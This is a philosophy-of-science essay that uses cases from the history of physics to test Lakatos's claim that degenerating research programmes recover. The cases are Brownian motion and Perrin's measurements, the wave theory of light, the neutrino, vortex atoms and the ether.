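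Lakatos exaggerates when he writes (p. 73) that Brownian motion was "in the middle of the battlefield" for nearly a century. Hardly anyone connected it with the theory of heat before the 1860s, when a few scientists suggested that molecules of the liquid were knocking the particles about. In 1888 Louis-Georges Gouy saw that this explanation threatened the second law of thermodynamics, since a particle that drifts upwards gets the energy to rise from the liquid's heat.

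People who tried to test the idea calculated a particle's speed by dividing the distance it moved by the time. But a particle changes direction far too often for anyone to follow. By equipartition, a resin particle half a micrometre in radius should move at several millimetres a second, thousands of times faster than it appears to move when watched for one second.

In 1905 Einstein calculated the average squared distance a particle travels from its starting point, a quantity that observers could measure. William Sutherland in Australia had also derived Einstein's formula for diffusion but had not applied it to Brownian motion. Smoluchowski published his own theory in 1906, and Paul Langevin gave a short derivation in 1908.

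Take motion along one horizontal line, where x is the particle's position, v its speed and m its mass. The liquid resists with a force of 6πηav, by a law due to George Stokes, where a is the particle's radius and η the liquid's viscosity. The molecules also give it a random push F. Newton's law is then

m dv/dt = −6πηav + F

Multiply both sides by x and average over many particles. The pushes are as likely to be one way as the other, wherever the particle is, so the average of xF is zero. Since x dv/dt equals d(xv)/dt − v², and angle brackets stand for averages,

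m d⟨xv⟩/dt = m⟨v²⟩ − 6πηa⟨xv⟩

Equipartition gives m⟨v²⟩ = kT. For a particle this small, ⟨xv⟩ settles to a constant value in less than a millionth of a second, after which the left-hand side is zero and ⟨xv⟩ = kT/(6πηa). The rate at which ⟨x²⟩ grows is 2⟨xv⟩, so after a time t

⟨x²⟩ = 2Dt, where D = kT/(6πηa)

For a particle of radius 0.5 micrometres in water at 20 °C, kT is 4.05 × 10⁻²¹ joules and the viscosity η is 0.001 pascal-seconds, so the diffusion coefficient D is about 4.3 × 10⁻¹³ square metres per second. After 60 seconds, ⟨x²⟩ is 5.2 × 10⁻¹¹ square metres. Its square root is about 7 micrometres, a distance that can be measured with a good microscope. After four minutes the distance is only twice as great, because it grows with the square root of the time. This explains why earlier observers got a different speed whenever they changed the interval between observations.

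Because k equals R/N, and R was already known, measuring the distance also gives Avogadro's number.

### Perrin's measurements

Jean Perrin, a French physicist, started from a different consequence of the theory. Air thins out with height because gravity pulls its molecules down while their motion scatters them. If particles suspended in water behave like very large molecules, they should thin out in the same way, but over a tiny distance. If n₀ is their concentration at one level and n the concentration at a height h above it, then

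n = n₀ exp(−Mgh/kT)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and M is the particle's mass minus the mass of the water it displaces. Air becomes half as dense over a height of nearly six kilometres. For resin balls 0.2 micrometres in radius and 1.2 times as dense as water, the halving distance is about 0.04 millimetres.

Chalmers (2009), in *The Scientist's Atom and the Philosopher's Stone*, describes how Perrin tested this in 1908. He used a centrifuge to sort balls of resin by size, which could take months. He measured their density and radius by three methods each, so that an error in one would show up as a disagreement with the others. To find the concentration at a given height, he narrowed the view until he could see no more than about six particles, counted them in 200 brief flashes of light, and added up the counts. The particles thinned out with height as the formula predicted.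 When he disturbed them by cooling the bottom of the liquid, they returned to the same arrangement once the temperature evened out.

The result for N was about 7 × 10²³, close to earlier estimates from gases. It could have been very different, since the formula would have made N infinite if the particles had all sunk to the bottom and zero if they had stayed evenly spread.

Perrin and his students then tested Einstein's formula by marking a particle's position at intervals of half a minute to two minutes. They also tested Einstein's similar formula for how far a particle turns. For this Perrin made larger balls, some with flaws inside that let him see them rotate, and added urea to the water to keep them from sinking. Across all the experiments, he varied the mass of the particles by a factor of 70,000 and the viscosity of the liquid by a factor of 330. All three kinds of measurement gave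 values of N within a few per cent of one another and about 16 per cent above the modern value of 6.02 × 10²³.

*Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science* counts thirteen ways of finding N in Perrin's account, including these three, which were his own. The others used phenomena as different as the viscosity of gases, the blue of the sky and radioactivity. If molecules did not exist, there would be no reason for such different measurements to give nearly the same number.

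Ostwald accepted atomism in 1908, citing Perrin's work as well as Thomson's on the electron. The historian Stephen Brush has questioned whether Perrin's work deserved so much credit, since physicists had had several ways of estimating N since about 1870. But besides another value for N, Perrin provided the first direct evidence for the random fluctuations that Boltzmann had relied on in his replies about the second law. Van Fraassen values the work because, in his view, it completed a long effort to connect every important quantity in the theory with something measurable. He thinks philosophers misdescribe it when they treat it mainly as a proof that atoms exist.

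### What recovered, and who produced it

Einstein's formula met Lakatos's conditions for a comeback because it added content to the theory and observation confirmed a prediction that nobody had been able to make before. The recovery did not resolve the specific-heat anomaly, however. Equipartition holds for Brownian particles, which are so heavy that the steps in their energy are too small to matter, but it fails for the vibrations of molecules. Physicists discussed this failure at the first Solvay Conference in 1911, which Perrin attended.

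If the hard core includes Newton's laws for molecules, the programme recovered in 1908 but soon lost part of its core to quantum theory. If the core is only that heat is the random motion of molecules, the recovery was permanent. Maxwell himself had said that the theory might need to change fundamentally while he continued to use it, so a historian does not have to invent the second version afterwards to save the case, as happens with the unity of matter in Prout's programme. Even so, the theory that recovered was a modern scientific one, not the atomism of ancient Greece. *Atomism Vindicated?* argues that knowledge of atoms came from experiments and owed little to that philosophical tradition.

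The people who brought about the recovery mostly believed in molecules already. Einstein said his main aim had been to find facts that would guarantee the existence of atoms of a definite size. Perrin, according to the Linda Hall Library, was committed to atoms early, and in 1901 he proposed a model of the atom resembling a small solar system. His first experiments seem to have been independent of Einstein's papers. Both men used the ideas of equipartition and random molecular motion, which Maxwell and Boltzmann had developed. The scientists who found isotopes, by contrast, did not need Prout's hypothesis.

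Supporters of the kinetic theory also had help from outside their field. Perrin's work depended on a new kind of microscope that Henry Siedentopf and Richard Zsigmondy had invented in 1903, and Brown's observation had come from botany. If everyone had abandoned the kinetic theory in 1890, physicists would probably still have accepted atoms within a few decades, because research on electrons and radioactivity provided independent evidence for them.

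Boltzmann's statistical account of entropy would have been harder to replace. In the late 1890s, Boltzmann's persistent criticism led Planck to change his approach to irreversibility. Planck then used Boltzmann's method of counting arrangements to interpret his own radiation formula of 1900, the work that began quantum theory. The persistence of a few theorists therefore contributed to a major advance before the kinetic theory had recovered.

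## The wave theory of light from Huygens to Fresnel

In 1690 the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens published a theory in which light is a disturbance spreading through an invisible medium, the ether, much as sound spreads through air. Newton and his followers treated light as a stream of particles. For a century after Huygens few people worked on the wave theory, whereas physicists kept working on the kinetic theory of gases even in its worst decades. Thomas Young in London and Augustin Fresnel in Paris then developed the wave theory, and by the early 1830s most scientists preferred it. Lakatos thought that Fresnel's theory was clearly better than Newton's by 1830, but that Fresnel had first adopted the wave idea as a matter of taste (*Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, p. 178).

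### What the two theories explained in 1700

Huygens supposed that every point a wave reaches sends out a small wave of its own. The surface that touches all these small waves is the next position of the main wave, called the wavefront. When a slanting wavefront enters water, the part that enters first slows down and the wavefront swings round. If i is the angle between the ray and the perpendicular in air, and r the angle in water,

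sin i / sin r = speed in air / speed in water

The measured ratio is about 4/3, so light should travel in water at three quarters of its speed in air. Huygens also explained why a crystal called Iceland spar splits a ray in two, by supposing that the crystal carries both spherical and flattened waves.

Newton obtained the same law of sines in the *Principia*. The Victorian philosopher William Whewell notes that the proof assumes forces that act on light only at very small distances. Such a force pulls a particle straight down into the water and leaves its speed along the surface unchanged. That speed is the particle's total speed times sin i in air, and times sin r in water, so

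sin i / sin r = speed in water / speed in air

On this theory, the ratio of 4/3 means that light travels faster in water. Nobody in 1700 could measure which was right.

Sharp shadows are easy to explain if light consists of particles flying in straight lines. They are harder to explain if light is a wave, because sound goes round corners, and Newton argued that any motion spreading through a fluid must fan out after it passes an opening. Huygens answered that the small waves that make up light are too feeble to see except where many arrive together, but he could not calculate how feeble they were.

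Newton's work on colour was also far ahead. His 1672 paper linked the colour of a ray to how strongly a prism bends it (Fara 2015, *Newton shows the light*). He later studied the coloured rings that appear between a lens and flat glass, and attributed them to "fits" of easy reflection and easy transmission that recur at regular intervals along a ray. Huygens's waves were separate pulses with no regular spacing, so his theory had no wavelength and no account of colour. Lakatos is therefore wrong to write on page 71 that Huygens's first model described interference, the pattern of light and dark that regular waves produce when they overlap.

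### A century of little work

Newton's authority cannot fully explain why the wave theory was suppressed for so long, although Merz (1906), in a history of European thought, says it was enough. The bookseller Powell's summarises a study by the historian Casper Hakfoort, who found that the debate got properly under way only when the Swiss mathematician Leonhard Euler published a wave theory in 1746, and that Newton's theory became dominant in Germany only around 1795. Wave theorists also still had no convincing explanation of shadows, which was a scientific reason to prefer particles.

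Euler supposed that light waves follow one another at regular intervals and that their frequency determines colour, as the frequency of sound determines pitch. This added to Huygens's theory, but neither Euler nor his followers worked out what happens when such waves overlap.

The wave theory in these years is better described as undeveloped than as degenerating or dormant. It was a century old, but people had done so little work on it that they could not say whether it implied sharp shadows. It was not degenerating, because its supporters had produced few versions of it and its clearest new prediction, that light slows down in water, was untested. It was not quite dormant either, since Euler and a few others defended it.

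### Young's principle of interference

Young, a physician, told the Royal Society in 1801 that two sets of waves from the same source combine when they reach a point by different routes. The light is brighter if their crests arrive together, but if the crests of one set arrive with the troughs of the other, the two cancel and the point is dark.

Young reported his best evidence in a lecture on 24 November 1803. Simon, in *Thomas Young’s Bakerian lecture*, describes how Young made a hole in a window shutter and covered it with thick paper pierced with a fine needle. He held a strip of card about a thirtieth of an inch wide in the thin beam of sunlight and saw light and dark bands inside its shadow. When he blocked the light on one side of the card, the bands vanished, so they needed light from both sides.

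Young described his more famous arrangement, with two slits, in lectures he published in 1807. (Lakatos dates it to 1802.) Suppose the slits are a distance d apart and the screen is a much larger distance L away. A point on the screen at a distance x from the centre line is farther from one slit than from the other by about xd/L. The point is bright when this difference is a whole number of wavelengths, so the distance between neighbouring bright bands is

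λL/d

where λ is the wavelength. With slits half a millimetre apart, a screen one metre away and orange light of wavelength 0.0006 millimetres, the spacing is 0.0006 × 1000 / 0.5 = 1.2 millimetres. The bands are visible to the naked eye, although the wavelength is 2,000 times smaller.

Young gave no measurements for the two slits, but he worked out wavelengths from other data, including Newton's measurements of the coloured rings. He put the wavelength of the extreme red at about 1/36,000 of an inch and that of the extreme violet at about 1/60,000, close to the modern values.

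Young also successfully predicted a result that was not yet known. Newton's rings have a dark spot at the centre, where the two pieces of glass touch. He explained this by supposing that light shifts by half a wavelength when it reflects from a denser medium, but not when it reflects from a rarer one. If a liquid of intermediate density filled the gap between two different kinds of glass, both reflections would be of the same kind and the centre should be bright. He tried it with oil of sassafras between crown glass and flint glass, and the centre was bright.

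### What Young had and had not shown

In January 1803 Henry Brougham attacked Young in the *Edinburgh Review*. Achinstein, in *Waves and Scientific Method*, quotes Brougham's verdict that Young's paper was "destitute of every species of merit". Brougham objected that Young had put forward hypotheses instead of drawing conclusions from observations. Whewell points out that Brougham had done his own experiments on diffraction, the bending of light at the edges of objects, and had interpreted them in Newton's way. The biographical article *Thomas Young* (2008) says that Young's scientific colleagues at first took no interest in the wave theory and that his arguments never convinced them.

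Worrall (1976), in *Thomas Young and the ‘refutation’ of Newtonian optics*, argues that Young had not shown the wave theory to be superior. He rejects historians' usual explanations for why scientists ignored Young for so long, which assumed that he had. Most scientists accepted the wave theory in the late 1820s and early 1830s, and if Worrall is right, it was not unreasonable of them to wait until then.

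Young could calculate where the bright bands fall, but not how bright each point should be, and he had not explained why light would cast sharp shadows if it were a wave. He thought that the bands just outside a shadow came from light reflected off the object's edge. If so, the sharp edge of a razor should give fainter bands than its blunt back, but Fresnel later found no difference. A particle theorist could also accept Young's rule for where the bands fall and look for some other cause.

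The particle theory was still making progress. Pierre-Simon Laplace had explained the double refraction of Iceland spar by forces acting on particles. According to the website Superphysics, this success emboldened supporters of the particle theory to propose diffraction as the subject of a prize in March 1817.

By Lakatos's definitions, the experiment with sassafras oil made Young's version of the programme progressive, so Brougham was wrong to call such hypotheses useless. But the experiment did not show that the wave theory had superseded its rival. This is compatible with Lakatos's own account, since he says on page 72 that scientists recognised the two-slit experiment as crucial only after Fresnel had developed the theory much further.

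### Fresnel's integral and Poisson's spot

Fresnel was a government engineer who lost his post in 1815 for opposing Napoleon's return from Elba, and he used the free time to study diffraction. His first explanation resembled Young's, but for the prize competition he wrote one that combined Huygens's secondary waves with the principle of interference.

To find the brightness at a point on a screen, Fresnel divided the unobstructed part of the wavefront into tiny pieces, each of which sends a small wave to the point. The waves travel different distances, so some arrive at a crest while others arrive at a trough. Fresnel added them up, allowing for these differences, and squared the total to get the brightness. His diffraction integral is this sum for infinitely many infinitely small pieces.

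For a straight edge, the integral gives a few light and dark bands outside the shadow and light that fades rapidly inside it. With parallel light and a screen at a distance L, the bands are about √(λL) wide. For orange light and a screen one metre away, this is 0.8 millimetres, so the shadow looks sharp. For sound with a wavelength of one metre, it is one metre, which is why sound seems to go round corners and light does not. Newton's objection had depended on nobody knowing how short light waves are.

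Siméon Denis Poisson, one of the judges, preferred the particle theory. He saw that Fresnel's integral had a strange consequence: the centre of a small round disc's shadow should be as bright as if the disc were not there. Every point on the disc's rim is equally far from the centre of the shadow, so the small waves from the rim all arrive there in step. François Arago, another judge, tested this with a disc two millimetres wide and found the bright spot.

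Leconte, in *Predictive success, partial truth and skeptical realism*, reports a simpler proof that Fresnel added in a note. Divide the wavefront outside the disc into rings, so that light from each ring travels half a wavelength farther to the centre of the shadow than light from the ring inside it. Neighbouring rings then work against each other. If their contributions are a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, the total is

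a₁ − a₂ + a₃ − a₄ + … = ½a₁ + (½a₁ − a₂ + ½a₃) + (½a₃ − a₄ + ½a₅) + …

The contributions change so slowly from ring to ring that each bracket is almost zero, and the outermost rings contribute negligibly because their light arrives at a steep slant. Only ½a₁ remains. Removing the disc adds more rings in the middle, but the total is still half the contribution of the innermost ring, and the new innermost ring contributes nearly as much as the old one. By the same reasoning, a round hole that uncovers exactly two rings should give a dark centre because a₁ − a₂ is almost zero, and experiment confirmed this too.

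Joseph-Nicolas Delisle and Giacomo Maraldi had seen the spot about a century earlier, but Fresnel and his judges did not know this. Even so, the spot was certainly use-novel, because Fresnel had not designed his theory to produce it.

The Académie des sciences itself now says that some historians think the well-known story of the spot converting the Académie is embellished and that the conversion was far from massive. Leconte cites Worrall's later suggestion that the spot may have carried little weight as evidence. *State of the field*, a review of work on novel prediction, lists the philosopher Ronald Giere on the other side. Worrall thinks the judges were more impressed by Fresnel's exact results for a straight edge, where the bands were already known. If so, they gave credit for known facts, as they should by the standard of use-novelty.

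The success also did not prove that every part of Fresnel's theory was true. Leconte points out that Fresnel's short proof defines brightness by the speed of ether particles, and physicists no longer believe that the ether exists.

### Sideways vibrations

Huygens noticed, but could not explain, that a ray that has passed through one crystal of Iceland spar may or may not split again in a second, depending on how the second crystal is turned. If light waves vibrated along their direction of travel, as sound waves do, turning the crystal around that direction should make no difference. Newton used Huygens's observation against the wave theory and suggested that rays of light have sides. In 1808 Étienne-Louis Malus found that light reflected from glass behaves in a similar way, and he called such light polarised.

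Fresnel and Arago then found that two beams polarised at right angles to each other do not produce interference bands. In 1821 Fresnel proposed that light vibrates entirely at right angles to its direction of travel. Up-and-down vibrations cannot cancel side-to-side ones, which explained the missing bands. But fluids do not carry sideways vibrations, so the ether had to be rigid like a solid, even though the planets move through it freely.

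Fresnel's hypothesis that light waves are transverse at first looked like an ad hoc repair, because he had introduced it to fit known results and it required an implausible ether. But it soon led to new predictions. Fresnel's theory implied that in some doubly refracting crystals, such as topaz, neither of the two rays obeys the ordinary law of refraction, although physicists believed that one always did. He confirmed the prediction. In 1832 William Rowan Hamilton deduced from Fresnel's equations that a ray entering such a crystal in a particular direction should spread into a hollow cone, and Humphrey Lloyd observed the cone within months.

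| Result | Temporally novel? | Use-novel? |
|---|---|---|
| Bands outside the shadow of a straight edge (1818) | No. Francesco Grimaldi had described such bands in 1665 | Partly. Fresnel wanted to explain them, but took the wavelength from a separate experiment |
| Bright spot behind a disc | To everyone involved, though two people had seen it before | Yes |
| No interference between beams polarised at right angles | No. The experiment came first | No |
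| Neither ray in topaz obeys the ordinary law | Yes | Yes |
| Hollow cone of light (1832) | Yes | Yes |
| Light travels more slowly in water (measured in 1850) | Yes | Yes |

### How far the particle theory had fallen behind

In 1833 the English physicist Baden Powell graded the wave and particle theories on 23 optical phenomena. Achinstein gives the totals, which he takes from the historian Geoffrey Cantor.

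| Powell's grade | Wave theory | Particle theory |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect explanation | 18 | 5 |
| Imperfect explanation | 3 | 6 |
| No explanation | 2 | 12 |

Powell favoured waves, so his grades are not neutral, but Achinstein says people generally agreed about which theory explained more. The wave theory still had trouble explaining dispersion, in which a prism bends different colours by different amounts. In his long review of 1827, the astronomer John Herschel asked readers not to condemn the theory for this until they had seen how much else it could explain.

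Whewell reports another of Herschel's opinions, that the particle theory might have been just as successful if people had worked on it as hard, and calls it extravagant. Herschel was right that a programme's record depends partly on how many people work on it. But the particle theory had had a century of attention and the help of Laplace and Malus, so neglect is a much better excuse for the wave theory's record in 1800 than for the particle theory's.

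Particle theorists explained diffraction by forces from the obstacle that attract some particles of light and repel others. Fresnel found that the pattern did not depend on the mass or shape of the diffracting body, although known forces depend on both. Achinstein turns this into an argument about probabilities. Let P be the particle theory and A the assumption that these forces exist. By the rules of probability,

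p(P) ≤ p(A) / p(A given P)

If the forces have a probability of, say, 0.9 given the particle theory but only 0.01 on the evidence as a whole, then the particle theory has a probability of at most about 0.011. The arithmetic is correct, but a particle theorist would not accept the figure of 0.01, because anyone who gives the particle theory an even chance must give the forces a probability of at least 0.45. Fresnel's finding is better evidence in a simpler form, which is that particle theorists' only explanation of diffraction required a force unlike any other.

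Cantor and the philosopher Larry Laudan argued that the two sides also disagreed about method. In their view, wave theorists judged a hypothesis by its consequences, while particle theorists accepted only generalisations from observation. Achinstein replied that wave theorists reasoned from observation too, as Fresnel did about forces. If Cantor and Laudan are right, scientists could not simply compare the two theories' successes, as Lakatos wanted, because they disagreed about what should count as a success. Brougham's review partly supports them, but Powell's table suggests that by 1833 comparing explanations had become a normal way to argue.

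Buchwald, in *The Rise of the Wave Theory of Light*, raises a different problem for the philosophers' version. Supporters of the rival to Fresnel's theory, which he calls "selectionism", treated a beam as a bundle of separate rays and explained polarisation by how a crystal or mirror selects among them. They could do this without deciding whether the rays consisted of particles. The hard core they defended may therefore have been the reality of rays, which Lakatos leaves out when he describes a contest between waves and particles.

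Lakatos's date of 1830 also makes the change look tidier than it was. *Theories, Experiments, and Human Agents* (1992) describes vigorous debate among British physicists from the 1830s to the 1850s. *Reconstruction of the Optical Revolution* (2023) notes that the historian Eugene Frankel thought the wave theory needed social and political factors to win. Such factors may explain when the Academy's members changed sides, but not why Lloyd saw a cone of light where Hamilton had predicted it.

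Léon Foucault compared the speed of light in air and water in 1850. He reflected a beam from a rapidly spinning mirror to a fixed one and back. The spinning mirror turned slightly before the light returned, which shifted the image, and a longer delay gave a larger shift. Light takes about 10 billionths of a second to cross three metres of air. For three metres of water, the wave theory predicted about 13.3 billionths of a second and the particle theory 7.5. Foucault found that light took longer in water. Before Fresnel, both sides had agreed that this measurement would decide between the theories, but Lakatos notes on page 172 that it had little effect because the dispute was already settled.

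### Whether Fresnel revived Huygens's programme

Huygens held that light is a motion in an ether and that every point of a wave sends out a small wave of its own. Fresnel kept both ideas but replaced Huygens's irregular pulses with regular waves, and later made the vibrations transverse. Huygens's explanation of refraction did not depend on the features Fresnel changed. If the two shared ideas form the hard core, Fresnel was working on Huygens's programme.

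Fresnel did not set out to develop Huygens's theory. Buchwald shows that he explained diffraction with rays before he turned to Huygens's principle, and Huygens's geometrical plan contained nothing like the addition of waves that made Fresnel's theory powerful. By Lakatos's standards, this makes the change a creative shift in an old programme. It does not count as a recovery, because the programme had not been degenerating before Young and Fresnel took it up.

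"Taste" also understates Fresnel's reasons for trying waves. Achinstein lists the constant speed of light among the facts that particle theorists could explain only by making improbable assumptions. They had to suppose that a candle and a star emit particles at the same speed. The speed of a wave depends on the medium, so in a wave theory light from every source should travel equally fast. This was a good reason to work on the wave theory, though in 1815 it was not enough to establish it.

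Physicists might have had a successful wave theory decades earlier if a few more people had worked on it. Euler knew enough mathematics to write down an integral like Fresnel's, and Young's experiments with a card and a pinhole needed no new technology. The case is therefore a reason to try out undeveloped programmes.

### Light quanta and Newton's particles

The particle theory may seem to have made a comeback of its own. In 1905 Einstein proposed that light of frequency ν carries its energy in separate portions, or quanta, of size hν, where h is Planck's constant. When light falls on a metal, each quantum can give its energy to one electron. If the electron needs an energy W to escape, it comes out with at most

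E = hν − W

A quantum of violet light has about 3.1 electronvolts of energy and a quantum of red light about 1.8. It takes about 2.3 electronvolts to release an electron from sodium, so faint violet light can do it and bright red light cannot. Einstein predicted the straight-line relation between E and ν before anyone had established it, and Robert Millikan confirmed it about ten years later. In 1923 Arthur Compton showed that X-rays bounce off electrons as particles would.

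Newton's programme recovered after some 75 years if its hard core was only that light comes in separate pieces, but not if the core was what its supporters defended. Newton and his followers held that light particles obey the laws of mechanics and change direction because forces act on them, which implied that they speed up in water. Einstein kept none of this. He used a wave's frequency to define the energy of a quantum, and he expected physicists to keep the wave theory for diffraction, reflection and refraction. Even when physicists send light through two slits one quantum at a time, the arrivals gradually build up bands with Young's spacing.

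Calling it a recovery would make recoveries too easy to find. Light has to be either continuous or divided into portions, so any later theory will resemble one of the old ones in this respect. Whether Prout's hypothesis recovered also depended on how much of its core a historian was willing to leave out. If a resemblance of this kind counts as a recovery, hardly any programme can fail for good, and the fact that some recover is no longer a reason to be patient with any of them.

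Physicists arrived at light quanta by working on the wave theory, which had replaced Newton's particle theory. In 1887, during experiments that confirmed the existence of electromagnetic waves, Heinrich Hertz discovered that light affects electric sparks. This was the first sign of the photoelectric effect, which Einstein later explained with light quanta. Planck found his constant while studying radiation that he too treated as waves. Nothing suggests that physicists would have reached the quantum sooner if some of them had spent the nineteenth century defending Newton's particles.

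## Programmes that did not recover, and how often patience pays

Lakatos and his followers mostly chose cases in which an old idea later did well. These cases can show that degenerating programmes sometimes recover, but not how often. Suppose historians have found four recoveries. That would be half of all degenerating programmes if there had been only eight, but one in a thousand if there had been 4,000. A recovery rate of one half would give a scientist in a declining programme good reason to stay. But historians looking for recoveries would have found the same four in either case, so finding them does not help us decide between the two rates.

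Fewer than four of these episodes are clear examples of a degenerating programme that recovered. Copernican astronomy before the telescope and the early wave theory of light were not clearly degenerating, and Prout's hypothesis recovered only on a narrow view of its hard core. The kinetic theory is the best example, although its progress had only slowed.

Failures are harder to count than recoveries because supporters of a failed programme retire or change subject, and later scientists have little reason to read their papers. The failures historians remember tend to be large ones with famous supporters.

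### Energy conservation and its rival

One dispute in nuclear physics produced both a recovery and a failure. Most physicists had assumed that energy is conserved in every atomic event. By 1933 beta decay seemed to have refuted this assumption, but the assumption turned out to be right. Bohr's rival idea, that energy is conserved only on average, failed twice.

James Chadwick discovered in 1914 that the electrons from beta decay have a continuous range of energies. As Lakatos recounts in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (pp. 81–86), nobody at first thought this threatened the conservation of energy. In 1922 Lise Meitner and Charles Ellis proposed rival explanations within ordinary atomic physics, both of which made new predictions. Meitner thought some of the electrons came from the nucleus and others from the shells around it, while Ellis thought they all came from the nucleus.

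In 1927 Ellis and William Wooster tested whether the electrons from radium E all started with the same energy and some then lost part of it inside the atom. They measured the heat from radium E in a container thick enough to stop every electron. The container should also have caught any energy lost inside the atom, so each decay would have given about 1.05 million electronvolts, the highest energy measured for a single electron from radium E. They found only about 350,000, so two thirds of the energy was missing. Meitner repeated the measurement with Wilhelm Orthmann, confirmed the result in 1930, and found no gamma rays that could account for the difference.

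The Bohr–Kramers–Slater theory of 1924 implied that when an X-ray bounces off an electron, the scattered ray and the recoiling electron need not appear at the same time. In 1925 Walther Bothe and Hans Geiger set up a counter for each and found that the counters responded together far more often than they would have by chance. Arthur Compton and Alfred Simon found that the directions of the ray and the electron were also correlated. Physicists dropped the theory, though Lakatos thinks the new quantum mechanics did as much to end it as the experiments did.

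Bohr continued to believe that strict conservation of energy would have to be abandoned. Around 1928 he considered whether energy created in beta decay might power the stars, but he never published the idea, and nobody could have tested it in that form.

Pauli proposed the neutrino in 1930, in a joking letter to a conference in Tübingen. He was so unsure of it that he would not let a 1931 lecture on it be printed. The new particle also seemed to solve a puzzle about nitrogen. Physicists thought the nitrogen nucleus contained 14 protons and 7 electrons. Each of these 21 particles has a spin of one half, so their total spin should not be a whole number, but measurements showed that it was. An odd number of extra particles with spin one half would make the total a whole number. The neutron, discovered in 1932, solved the puzzle instead. The nucleus contains 7 protons and 7 neutrons, and 14 particles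 of spin one half have a whole-number total.

The neutrino's new prediction concerned the fastest electrons. If an electron and a neutrino share the energy of each decay, the fastest electrons are those whose neutrinos took almost nothing, so their energy should equal the full amount released. Ellis and Nevill Mott saw how to check this with thorium C, a form of bismuth that turns into lead by two routes. In one it emits a beta particle and then an alpha particle, and in the other the order is reversed. Both routes begin and end with the same nuclei, so they must release the same total. With modern values in millions of electronvolts, taking the upper limit for each beta decay and including gamma rays, the totals are

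2.252 + 8.954 = 11.206 and 6.207 + 4.999 = 11.206

Ellis's student William Henderson measured the upper limits in 1934, and they supported Pauli. Lakatos reports that Bohr was unimpressed, because he expected someone to develop a theory of average conservation that would explain such results. No one developed such a theory. When Shankland's experiment of 1936 seemed to contradict Bothe and Geiger, Rudolf Peierls suggested that energy might not be constant even on average. But other physicists could not reproduce Shankland's result, and the revival ended within months.

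The conservation programme looked bad for about seven years, from the heat measurement of 1927 to Henderson's result. In a footnote, Lakatos doubts whether Fermi's narrower neutrino programme was progressive between 1936 and 1950, and calls the verdict after 1950 "still not crystal clear". This seems too severe for the period after 1950, because in 1956 Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected neutrinos from a nuclear reactor, 26 years after Pauli's letter.

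### The vortex atom

In 1858 Hermann von Helmholtz proved that a ring of spinning fluid, like a smoke ring, would last for ever in a fluid without friction. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed in 1867 that atoms are such rings in the ether. The theory explained why atoms are permanent and come in a limited number of kinds, since a ring knotted in one way can never change into a ring knotted in another. The rings could also vibrate, which might account for the lines in an element's spectrum.

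*The Vortex Atom* (Kragh, 2002) describes the vortex theory of atoms as widely popular in Victorian Britain. About 25 scientists wrote some 60 papers on it. *Vortices and atoms in the Maxwellian era* (Falconer, 2019) traces two decades of vigorous work on vortices after Helmholtz, mostly by British physicists and mathematicians who were interested in Maxwell's model of the electromagnetic field as well as in atoms.

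The theory was unusually free of ad hoc repairs. Maxwell praised it in 1875 because the laws of fluid motion fix all the properties of a ring once it exists, which leaves the theorist nothing to adjust. But the mathematics was so hard that supporters could derive almost nothing to compare with experiments. One consequence they could derive was awkward. If a ring has radius R and the strength of its rotation is Γ, in a fluid of density ρ, then apart from factors that vary slowly,

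speed ∝ Γ/R and energy ∝ ρΓ²R

A vortex ring that gains energy grows wider and slows down, whereas in the kinetic theory the molecules of a hotter gas move faster. No one could derive gravity satisfactorily from the rings either, or show that they were stable when disturbed. Thomson had lost faith in the theory by about 1890, although a few people still took it seriously in 1906.

Lakatos allows that it may take decades of mathematics to get a testable result from a good programme. Supporters of vortex atoms could have used this excuse in 1880, and nobody could have shown that they were wrong. But after more than twenty years without a confirmed new prediction, the programme was degenerating by Lakatos's definition. It did help to start the mathematical theory of knots, through tables of knots that Thomson's friend Peter Guthrie Tait drew up and hoped would correspond to the elements.

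### The mechanical ether

The search for a mechanical ether lasted longer and had more to its credit. After Fresnel proposed in 1821 that light vibrates sideways, physicists tried to work out what kind of substance could carry such waves. Many treated the ether as an elastic solid. If its density is ρ, its resistance to a change of shape is μ and its resistance to compression is K, it can carry two kinds of wave:

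speed of sideways waves = √(μ/ρ)

speed of lengthwise waves = √((K + 4μ/3)/ρ)

If the ether were an elastic solid, a sideways light wave striking a surface at a slant should also produce lengthwise waves, but none had been observed. In 1837 George Green made K, the ether's resistance to compression, so large that lengthwise waves would travel almost infinitely fast and carry off hardly any energy. His theory still gave the wrong amount of reflected light for one direction of vibration. In 1888 Thomson instead set K equal to −4μ/3, where μ is the ether's rigidity, which reduced the speed of the lengthwise waves to zero. A substance with a negative K tends to collapse, so he had to assume that something held the ether in place at its outer edge. Both men chose K to remove an unwanted wave, and neither choice led to a confirmed new prediction.

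Maxwell had more success. In 1861 and 1862 he pictured the ether as spinning cells with small particles rolling between them, and calculated that waves in it should travel at about the measured speed of light. He soon restated his equations without the cells. Hertz confirmed the equations when he produced electromagnetic waves in the 1880s, but his experiments gave no particular support to the model of spinning cells.

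The clearest failure came in 1887, when Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the earth's motion through the ether. They split a beam of light, sent the halves along perpendicular paths and recombined them to form interference bands. Turning the apparatus by 90 degrees should have shifted the bands by 2Lv²/(λc²), where L is the length of each path, v the earth's speed, c the speed of light and λ its wavelength. With L = 11 metres, v = 30 kilometres a second and λ = 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ metres, the expected shift was 0.4 of the distance between bands. Michelson and Morley found less than a twentieth of this.

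George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz suggested that moving objects shrink by just enough to hide their motion through the ether. In 1905 Einstein obtained the same result without an ether. Dayton Miller kept repeating the Michelson–Morley experiment, and in 1925 he announced that he had detected some motion. Oliver Lodge, a prominent British physicist, was still defending the ether in the 1930s. In 1955 a study led by Robert Shankland attributed Miller's result to uneven temperatures and statistical error.

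### Whether cholesterol research is degenerating

According to the introduction to the collection by Frigg and colleagues, Worrall's 2025 chapter on cholesterol and cardiovascular disease examines two very influential medical claims. Worrall, once Lakatos's doctoral student, argues that the small research programmes that grew up to defend these claims have both consistently degenerated. In his view, doctors kept accepting one claim for many years after its programme began to degenerate, and almost all of them still accept the other.

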